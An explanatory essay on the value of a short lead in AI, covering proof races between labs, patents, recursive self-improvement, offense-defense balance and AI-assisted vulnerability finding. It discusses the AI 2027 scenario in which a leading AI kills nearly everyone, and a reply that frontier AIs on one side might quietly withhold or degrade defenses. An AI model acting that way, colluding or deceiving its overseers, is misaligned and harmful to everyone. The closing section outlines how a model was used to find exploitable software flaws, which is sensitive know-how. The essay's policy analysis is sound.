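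On October 6, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. On October 26, both companies announced that they had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems (Novaknown, *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, working with the company's model Claude. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026).

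The closest finish came on November 23, when Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, which mathematicians had been trying to do since 1979. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the problem using the permanent, a sum of products of the numbers in a square table. The theorem means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic, which used an internal version of Claude, published first, and OpenAI followed about four hours later, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). The two proofs share some ideas but differ in key steps.

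Anthropic's result was also stronger. For a table with n rows, Anthropic proved that the number of operations grows at least as fast as e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. In OpenAI's version, the exponent is 5/4 instead of 4/3, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. miho (2026), in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, still credits OpenAI, calling the proofs independent and naming OpenAI first.

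Proofs announced four hours apart were not necessarily finished four hours apart, because a company can hold back a finished proof and publish it as soon as a rival publishes. The file name of OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture includes the date September 23, which is 13 days before the paper's release.

Successful attempts can be very fast. In *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, Voss (2026) calls the result an "88-hour" proof. If such problems took four days on average, a company that started a week before an equal rival would win 91% of the time. The true average is probably longer, since companies have little reason to report failed attempts.

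### Outsiders and the question of credit

People outside the two companies also won races. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture implies that quantum computers need special patterns in their input to achieve certain enormous speedups. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says the company's research system had a complete proof during the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

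PSI won without training a frontier model, which supports the view that access is enough. But its system ran on a non-public Anthropic model that most of its potential rivals could not use. PSI could use that model only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic could presumably have tried the problem first.

When outsiders have the same model, the race may depend on who thinks of the question first and how they use the model. Hall describes one such case from July 2026 in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*. A doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers at the University of California solved the same problem using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways. Their proofs raised the question of how independent two discoveries are if they come from one model.

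Outsiders may also find that their best work gets less attention than it used to. In November, Yupan Liu proved with AI's help that a quantum computer can check just as much in an exchange of two messages as in a longer one. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, judges that as recently as 2025 this would have been among the year's top results in his field. By late 2026, the companies were publishing so much that he "had to remind" himself it had happened. Better AI may well have made Liu more productive, but how much attention the proof received depended on what others were proving that week.

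The most bitter dispute over credit concerned Navier–Stokes. Voss reports that Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been doing related work, partly with OpenAI's programming tool Codex. They said this work might have influenced the proof without OpenAI acknowledging it. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any ties to other research. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published an open letter criticizing AI laboratories for putting competitive speed ahead of checking results, crediting others and passing on understanding.

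Researchers who rent a model from a company that is also trying to solve their problem can't keep up without its AI, but using it means sending unfinished work to a competitor's computers. Running an open-weight model on their own machines would keep the work private, but that model would be a few months behind. If the problem takes only days to solve, they could easily lose the race because of that lag.

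### What the winner can keep

Once someone publishes a theorem, anyone can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic put their proofs on public websites, where anyone, including the other company, can build on them. Scientific credit goes to those who publish, so a leader that wants credit has to share its knowledge.

Much of this knowledge gives nobody a new ability anyway. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says the theorem rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that most experts already doubted and doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers. A faster algorithm is more useful, but once published, it is just as useful to the leader's rivals.

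People with good AI may be able to use new mathematical results well before everyone else, because some proofs can be very hard to read without it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for years and found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI's help. The advantage should fade as clearer accounts appear. Four Stanford researchers, who had proved a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in August, are already writing a shorter account of PSI's proof for experts.

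A patent lets the winner publish an invention and still stop others from using it, typically for 20 years, so a lead of a few days can give decades of control. Suppose a company's AI can design a new class of battery materials three months before anyone else's can. If each design takes a week, the company could apply for a dozen patents before its rivals start. Once their AI catches up, the rivals would still have to pay for a license, find a different material or wait for the patents to expire.

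Better AI also makes it easier to invent around a patent, and a foreign government may choose not to enforce it. The leader also can't patent everything it finds. Mathematical theorems don't qualify, and Hill and Stein note that American law has excluded naturally occurring proteins too since 2013. But where patents apply, winning one race may help a firm win later ones. Hill and Stein cite Thompson and Kuhn (2020), who found that the winners of patent races innovated more afterwards, often in ways related to the original patent.

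The leader can also keep a discovery secret, but this works only until someone else makes the same discovery. For example, if the leader has a three-month head start over one equal rival and wins the race to solve a year-long problem, it has the discovery to itself for about 12.6 months on average. If faster research turns that into a month-long problem, it has only about 3.1 months. Faster research therefore makes the leader more likely to win but gives it less time to exploit what it has found.

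A few months may still be enough if the discovery improves the leader's own AI or exposes weaknesses in other people's systems. Aaronson believes AI companies are withholding cryptographic results of the second kind. For most commercial inventions, a patent protects the winner for much longer. But stronger patents do not necessarily lead firms to disclose more discoveries, according to *Preemption Games with Private Information*, which models firms that improve their inventions in secret and choose when to reveal them.

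Some inventions are also easier to hide than others. A competitor can buy a drug and analyze it, but may never see the process that makes it cheaply.

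## Whether a short lead can grow into a lasting one

A lead in AI would be worth far more than a few proofs or patents if the leader could use it to get further ahead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination.

The argument that a lead of a few months could grow into a lasting one has four premises: AI speeds up AI research; faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, so progress keeps accelerating; rivals can't copy the gains in time; and the leader can turn the gains into economic or military power before anyone else responds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that accepts all four. On this view, once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends only on how good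 the best AI is at research, so whoever automates it first can make even a small lead insurmountable.

### How growth changes a three-month lead

Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, three months later. If AI's ability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the ratio shrinks toward 1. But if growth speeds up enough as ability rises, the same three months give the leader a larger and larger advantage. A simple example is

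x′ = x²,

where x is ability and x′ is how fast it grows. Doubling ability then makes it grow four times as fast. The solution is x = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T. With time in years, the rival is at 1/(T − t + ¼), so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + 1/(4(T − t)).

| Time before the blow-up | Same gain every year | Doubling every six months | x′ = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
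| 3 months | 1.17 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1.15 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 1 week | 1.14 | 1.41 | 14 |

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that exponential growth preserves the ratios of power between competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth widens them. His worst case was a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies compute by 100, because whoever made that leap could find all the other improvements first.

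Real growth can't reach infinity. Suppose ability grows as x′ = x² but stops at a limit 100 times as high as the leader's ability a year before the equation would reach infinity. When the leader reaches the limit, it is 26 times as capable as a rival three months behind. Three months later the rival reaches the same limit, and the lead is gone. So even explosive growth gives only a temporary advantage, unless the leader uses those three months to stop the rival or to take something the rival can't take back.

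### How much AI speeds up AI research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

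Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. When Anthropic asked it to speed up code that trains a small model, it made the code 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude is weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, which made the researcher's choices easy to improve on, and had several models propose a next step. A copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, reports that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

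Faster work by engineers affects the lead only if the models improve faster. Linch (2026) reports in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that METR examined evidence from inside Anthropic and found that AI capabilities had improved twice as fast in 2026 as in the previous year and a half. METR attributed almost all the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Linch points out that research must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, because AI assistance doesn't directly give Anthropic more chips or data. For example, if half of progress used to come from better methods, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

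The first premise is therefore true, but followers seem to have sped up too. If the leaders had doubled their pace at the start of 2026 while a follower three months behind kept its old pace, the follower would have been about seven months behind by December. But Raschka found that the best open-weight model was about three months behind. Followers can also use AI in their research and learn from the leaders' models.

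### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback has to be to sustain growth. They measure its strength by how much faster algorithms improve when they are already 1% more efficient, with the same staff and chips. If algorithms improve less than 1% faster, growth gradually slows toward zero. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and above 1% it keeps accelerating without any further input. The three kinds of growth in the table correspond to 0%, 1% and 2%.

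Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure by measuring AI ability in points on Epoch AI's index. Algorithms have improved roughly in proportion to research effort, and making them about 15% more efficient adds one point. So the acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of February 2025. If those points made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's employees estimated, each point raised productivity by about 9%. That is below the required 15%, although the effect of each point seems to be rising.

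This result could easily be wrong. It assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of a tenth. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold would be about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. Other uncertainties point the opposite way. The fourfold gain is probably too high. AI companies have also greatly increased their use of AI in research, so progress may require more effort than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

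Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still magnify a lead that comes from something else. Suppose a company has more chips than its rivals, which keeps its models one point ahead, and nobody else can use those models. If each point makes its research 9% more productive, the one-point lead eventually adds about 0.6 of a point. That gain makes research more productive again and adds about another third of a point, and so on until the lead settles at about 2.4 points.

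Even a self-sustaining acceleration may be brief, because the parts of AI development that AI can't improve eventually hold back the rest. Companies also need to test new methods, and experiments already use most of their research compute. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics, than in everything at once. A leader could then be far ahead in programming but barely ahead in running a factory or negotiating a treaty.

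### Whether rivals can copy the gains

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI laboratories as a network through which improvements spread. In the model, closed laboratories that exchange little gradually diverge as differences in their internal feedback accumulate. The parameters are only illustrative, but the model shows why the third premise matters. If improvements spread quickly, one laboratory's progress also speeds up the others'.

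In practice, much of what leading laboratories develop gets out. A follower can train its model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. Asia Society argues that most or all laboratories do this, both with their own models and with one another's. It also notes that the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code leaked, and that unauthorized people reportedly gained access to the company's Mythos model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon matched Mythos on new tests of hacking ability.

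Leicht expects followers' lag of about four months to grow because they can distill only the models they can access. Frontier companies can use their best models to build the next ones and spend their revenue on more compute. They can also restrict access to their models, so followers have less to observe and copy.

Suppose a follower needs three months to match a model after its release. The follower is then four months behind a leader that releases each model one month after finishing it, and nine months behind a leader that waits six months. If ability doubles every six months, the longer wait raises the leader's advantage from 1.6 times to 2.8 times. The lag counted from release would be three months in both cases, so the small lags measured in 2026 can't rule out what Leicht predicts.

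A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales that could have paid for more chips, and a competitor may release an equally good model in the meantime. If a government or a very rich investor covered the lost income, the leader could hide its progress for longer.

### Whether the leader can act before others respond

The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI, unlike an atomic bomb, helps design better versions of itself. Still, if that monopoly didn't bring lasting dominance, an AI leader only three months ahead would have to act much faster and more ruthlessly to achieve it.

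A leader would first have to turn its AI's ideas into products. Leicht concedes that if a new material takes 24 months to reach the market, finding it a few months early makes little difference. He expects the head start to become more valuable as factories automate. Companies could then build a product, test it and feed the results back to their AI in quick cycles, and the leader would always be a few cycles ahead.

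Armed forces can also be slow to adopt new models. Asia Society notes that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive work. Suppose one country has a three-month lead but needs 12 months to certify a model, while its rival needs eight. The rival's forces will be using AI that is a month more advanced.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive strategic advantage may require a lead large enough to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, and that such a lead would be hard to establish. It adds that countries afraid of being left behind might resort to sabotage or even missile strikes. A visibly growing lead therefore gives rivals a reason to act while they still can. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that the mere expectation of an overwhelming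 and lasting advantage could drive states into a dangerous race.

### Buterin's objection and the replies

Other people's defenses may also improve while the leader pulls ahead. AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, has one ending in which the leading AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected in July 2025 that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same, even though the scenario also has cures for cancer and aging by 2029.

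Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings. He estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He thought that would stop even measles from spreading. The defenses wouldn't have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter the strongest AI from attacking.

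Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and discussed it with several other researchers. Abram Demski replied that the defenses would come from AI, and that in the scenario all the best AIs are on the same side, so they could fail to produce the defenses that mattered or produce poor versions. Tom Davidson thought people might notice, because the company's employees could ask human experts for the most promising defenses and become suspicious if the AI had left out a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that enough employees would ever agree on what the omission meant.

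They also disagreed about how long a lead would have to be. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead was probably too much for the defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, provided at least one had an AI it could trust. Davidson replied that building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years, so a six-month delay seemed fine.

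Buterin's objection therefore works only if the second-best AI is both close behind the best and independent of it. He accepts the first condition, writing that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up. He concludes that spreading AI widely makes the world safer because it keeps such a gap from opening. A decisive advantage for an AI also need not be one for the company that built it. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the company's leaders die along with everyone else.

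### Dominance through chips and deployment

A leader might also pull away without an acceleration in research. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Tobias Sytsma, models two economies that compete in technology, in how widely they use it and in hardware. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which feedback between these three keeps widening the gap, until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Self-improving AI is one way to reach that state. Another is a "development flywheel", in which wide use generates data that improves the models. The third is a "hardware moat", in which the leader spends its income from AI on more chips, which then increase that income.

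If two countries earn the same return on each chip and reinvest the same share, a country with 10% more chips stays 10% ahead. That percentage lead grows if returns increase with scale. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, an actor that trains its own models gets four times the output from twice the compute. If it reinvests a fixed share of that output, its compute x grows according to x′ = x², apart from a constant factor. The country that started with 10% more chips will then have twice as many as its rival by the time its own stock has grown tenfold.

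But if the follower can download the leader's models, it gets at least as much work out of each chip as the leader does. Its stock then grows by at least the same percentage, so the 10% gap doesn't widen. Publishing models can therefore block this route to dominance, even though it gives the follower no chips.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. Between 40% and 60% of the runs reached a point where the leader's income was 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing, depending on how long the initial advantage lasts and how quickly capital adjusts. Self-improving AI contributed to 96% of these cases. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached that point without it, almost all through the hardware moat. The median time to reach it was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though the fastest runs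 with an explosion took three years.

These percentages depend on which assumptions Sytsma chose to include, so they are not probabilities. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, leaves out alliances and third countries, and measures income rather than military power. Its results are more useful for comparing routes to dominance. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower slows the leader's research and limits its ability to expand. When the leader's income was already five times the follower's, the policy prevented dominance in over 90% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of cases with an intelligence explosion.

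## How the balance of attack and defence decides who gains

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what the defender must spend to prevent it. Because of this balance, a country with 100 times its rival's income may still be unable to conquer it. Suppose both countries spend the same share of their income on their forces. If a successful attack costs 200 times as much as the defense against it, the richer country fails. If it costs a thousandth as much, even the poorer country can successfully attack the richer one.

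### Why the balance is hard to measure

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, writes that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He asks how many dollars of defense it takes to offset a dollar of attack, and whether it is better to strike first with the forces both sides already have. The cost ratio determines how large a lead a state needs to conquer another. The incentive to strike first makes crises more dangerous, because a state that expects to lose by waiting may attack a rival it would rather leave alone.

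A lead brings little power when defense has a large advantage. Jervis argues that small states can then hold off bigger ones, and that all states become more equal in what they can do to each other.

Governments have often misjudged the balance of attack and defence. In 1914, most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly on land, as they had in Bismarck's wars, but trenches and machine guns produced a deadlock. They correctly expected defence to win at sea, where mines, submarines and coastal forts protected the ports. In 1939, the French expected another deadlock, but Germany defeated them within a year.

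Critics say the theory has no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, reply to both criticisms and define the balance as a ratio of costs. But that ratio depends on who is fighting and over what. Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, examined Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program. She concluded that the skill of the organizations involved plays a significant role, and that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure instead of information networks. ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6* summarizes her argument as saying that some kinds of offense have an advantage against some kinds of defense.

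Even before AI, scholars disagreed about whether hacking favored attackers, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), and *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that AI's net effect is not predetermined. A claim that AI favors attack therefore has to specify the kind of attack, the target and the defender.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that doubling both the attacker's and the defender's forces can greatly change the balance between them. It would change nothing if an attacker always needed three times the defender's forces. But a wall along half a border, for example, gives much less than half the protection of a full wall, because attackers can go around the end. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and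 Germany took advantage of the gap.

In a numerical example of their invasion model, a border has ten mountain passes, each with room for at most 1,000 soldiers from each side. To break through at a pass, the attacker must outnumber the defender there by more than two to one, and it loses two soldiers for every one the defender loses. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly across the passes. The attacker fills as many passes as it can.

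| Defending army | Defenders per pass | Attackers who get through if the armies are equal | If the attacker has twice as many soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

When both armies grow from 1,000 to 2,000 soldiers, the attacker benefits because it can break through two passes while the defenders are still spread thinly. Beyond about 3,000 soldiers each, further growth helps the defender, which is filling the gaps. Once there are 5,000 defenders, even an attacker with ten times as many soldiers gets nobody through, because only 1,000 fit into each pass.

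A lead in quality may still help in that case, even though a lead in numbers is worthless. If better weapons cut the attacker's losses from 2 soldiers per defender to 1.5, then 1,250 of its 5,000 soldiers would get through. The defender could stop them again by raising its army to about 6,700.

AI can shift the balance in this way without a new weapon, by letting both sides do more of what they already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the search for software flaws to favor attackers at first and defenders later, and think the same might happen with drone swarms.

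The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack and full coverage stops the attack. Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, 10 interceptors fired at 10 missiles let two through on average, and 100 fired at 100 let 20 through. More spending by both sides then keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that use diseases to future work.

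### Who gains from a large or a small lead

The value of a lead in AI depends on its size compared with the balance between attack and defence. Suppose a small lead is worth as much to a country as having 1.5 times its rival's military budget, and a large lead is worth as much as having ten times that budget.

| | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack costs a third as much as defense** | Both can attack: many small attackers | Only the leader can attack: one dominant attacker |
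| **Attack costs three times as much as defense** | Neither can attack: many secure actors | The leader can protect others, or conquer them |

Suppose a follower needs only a third of the leader's strength to attack. If the lead is small and the follower has two-thirds of the leader's strength, it can already attack, so catching up would add little to its ability to do harm. A large lead would prevent the attack by leaving the follower with only a tenth of the leader's strength. But if attacking took a thousandth of the resources that defending does, even a tenfold lead wouldn't protect the leader.

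A leader can protect many other countries when defense is cheaper than attack. Suppose an aggressor as strong as the follower threatens unarmed countries, and the leader has to station forces in each one because it doesn't know where the attack will come. If defense is cheaper, each country needs a force worth a third of the aggressor's budget, so a leader with ten times the aggressor's budget could guard 30 countries. If attack is cheaper, each country needs a force worth three times the aggressor's budget, and the same leader could guard only three.

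Protection is therefore scarcest where people need it most, which gives the protector power over them. Vitalik Buterin warns in *d/acc* (2025) that a world where attack is easy faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who poses as a protector and stays dominant permanently. Easy defense doesn't remove this risk if the lead is very large. In the example, a leader with ten times the follower's strength can still conquer the follower, so the countries under the leader's protection depend on its goodwill.

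A small shift toward defense can also make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then need large forces to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and cheaper. This result is about wars between states and would not apply to an attack that could kill most of a population.

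### Why a better model may not protect people from disease

A leader in AI may not be able to protect everyone else from biological threats. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their better models, or more copies of them, to detect and counter threats from weaker models. They expect this to work for some cyberattacks and disinformation, but warn that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker model.

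A lead in compute also does less to keep the abilities of specialized models scarce. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in the same year. A specialized model might therefore be within reach of a group that can't afford to train a frontier model.

Defenders have a harder job in biology than in software. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that programmers can fix a software flaw almost immediately, but nobody can rewrite the human body. Vaccines also have to be safe for healthy people, and someone has to test, manufacture and deliver them. If designing a vaccine takes one month and the other steps take nine, a model that designs it in a day would shorten the wait from ten months to about nine.

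Attackers face practical obstacles too. They need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and their mistakes can harm them. A model that gives good advice removes only some of these obstacles. Researchers cannot easily establish in public how much current models help, because a realistic test would be dangerous and developers have good reason to withhold the details.

Many experts nevertheless think attackers have the advantage. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* reports that people who work on biosecurity often call the field "offense-dominant". It also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who sees an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology but thinks new technology could shift the balance toward defense. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program aims to speed up such defenses. These judgments and intentions don't show how large the attacker's advantage is.

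The most promising defenses don't require a better model than the attacker's. Monitoring wastewater can reveal an outbreak early, and air filters remove germs whether or not anyone has identified them. Buterin estimated in 2024 that if each person with a disease would otherwise infect 18 others, cleaner indoor air might cut that to nine or fewer. At nine, an outbreak that started from one case would produce about 59,000 new cases in the fifth round of infections instead of 1.9 million. That would allow more time to develop a vaccine, but the outbreak would still grow ninefold each round. If each person would otherwise infect only 1.8 others, the same filters would cut that to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out.

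Such defenses depend on how many buildings have filters, not on who has the best AI. The Covid pandemic showed that defenses can be neglected even when people know how to make them. Scientists developed powerful vaccines within a year, although the first ones did more to reduce symptoms than to stop transmission. Buterin complains that governments then lost interest in vaccines and air filtering, though he thinks the neglected measures would need at most about $5 billion of public money.

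In biology, then, a lead in AI may be most useful as a warning. If a closed model becomes dangerously capable and its developer restricts access, defenders have perhaps three to eight months to prepare before open-weight models catch up. That is long enough to stock up on masks but probably too short to fit filters in most buildings.

Even a successful attacker may not gain much power. A contagious disease can spread back to the attacker's own population, so it is a poor way to conquer territory. It is more useful to someone who wants to destroy or make threats, and they may need only an adequate AI model.

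### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin wants people to shift the balance deliberately. He argues for speeding up technologies that make defense easier without giving more power to a central authority, an approach he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. His examples include protection from disease, software mathematically proven to work as intended, and Community Notes on the social network X, which favors corrections that people from across the political spectrum find helpful.

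Buterin also gives a political reason. He told 80,000 Hours that mountains helped Switzerland develop an unusually free form of government, whereas people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. This is weak evidence, since North Korea is also mountainous and is not free, but defensible borders may help a free country stay free.

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that AI will speed up research in many fields at once, and that an advantage for attack in even one of them could destabilize the world or cause human extinction. Buterin replied that strong defenses in one field can make up for weak ones in another. Cannons made castles useless, but he doubts that warfare as a whole clearly favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago. He added that good cybersecurity would prevent every catastrophe in which an AI has to hack something.

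Whether Buterin or Dai is right depends on whether the attacker has to get past both defenses or can choose between them. Suppose a gang wants to shut down a power plant. It has a 10% chance of hacking the plant's computers and a 50% chance of getting past the guards. If it needs to do both, it succeeds 5% of the time, and better cybersecurity that cuts the chance of hacking to 1% cuts the overall chance to 0.5%. If either is enough, the gang will try to get past the guards, and better cybersecurity makes no difference. Someone who spreads a disease doesn't have to hack anything, so Buterin's reply doesn't answer Dai's objection in that case, which matters most.

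Deterrence can sometimes make up for a missing defense. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, but several can retaliate. Deterrence works only if the victim can tell who attacked and the attacker has something to lose. Dai's objection is therefore stronger when the attackers are small, anonymous groups than when they are states.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that many defenses could take decades to build, while his critics expected AI to match people within about three years and far surpass them within another three. One of his two proposals in response is to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. Owners might perhaps also be liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure that equipment.

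If that isn't enough, Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large-scale AI chips could, for example, stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. That is a central power of the kind d/acc is meant to avoid. Buterin tries to limit this power by having each approval cover every chip at once, so that the three bodies couldn't shut down one company and spare another.

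### Whether the balance is the hinge of the dispute

The balance between attack and defense is central to the dispute where physical security is concerned. If defense is easy, a country with adequate AI can protect itself without catching up to the leader, and publishing a model's weights helps more countries do so. If attack is easy, publishing the weights helps more people do harm, and a lead of a few months gives the leader little protection.

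But the balance between attack and defence differs for each kind of attack, and one model can be useful for many of them. Weights that help a hospital repair its software may also help someone plan a biological attack. A developer deciding whether to publish them has to weigh both effects, even if defenders have the advantage in software.

Many economic conclusions stay the same whether attack or defence is stronger. A company with more chips can still do more work, the first firm to invent a drug can still patent it, and a campaign that reaches more voters can still change more minds. The balance matters in these cases mainly when someone can steal or destroy the source of the advantage. For example, a developer whose weights are easy to steal may lose its lead much sooner.

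Strong defenses also do little against economic pressure. Jervis thought in 1978 that nonmilitary means were rarely powerful enough to threaten a major state's vital interests. That may no longer hold if a country's companies, hospitals and ministries all rent their AI from one foreign supplier. The supplier could then demand higher prices or political concessions without using military force.

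## How long a head start in finding software flaws lasts

A lead of a few months in finding software flaws can protect people from hackers if they repair their software before the hackers catch up. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what its makers never meant to allow, such as reading a stranger's files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's makers don't know about yet, so they have had zero days to repair it. The repair is a patch, which is new code that users have to install.

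A defender's net time is the lag until attackers have equally good AI, minus the time the defender needs to act:

net time = lag − (time to find + time to fix + time to install).

Suppose defenders get a new model six months before attackers have its equal. They need one month to find a flaw, two to write the patch and five to install it everywhere. That takes eight months, so the last machines are exposed for two. If the software is a browser whose makers write the patch in two weeks and whose users install it in another two, the work takes only two months, and defenders finish four months before attackers have an equal model.

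### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use a lead in this way in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better at hacking than its predecessors. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*).

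Anthropic gave access to the model only to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, seven other launch partners, and over 40 more organizations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners could search their own programs and open-source ones for flaws, with up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic said it wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

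The search took little expertise. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws, and asked it to find a vulnerability. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and serious. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it.

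It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to handle video. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean that no slice is there. Ordinary frames have a few slices, but an attacker can build one with 65,536. The program then treats empty space as part of slice 65,535 and writes outside the memory it should be using. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to exploit.

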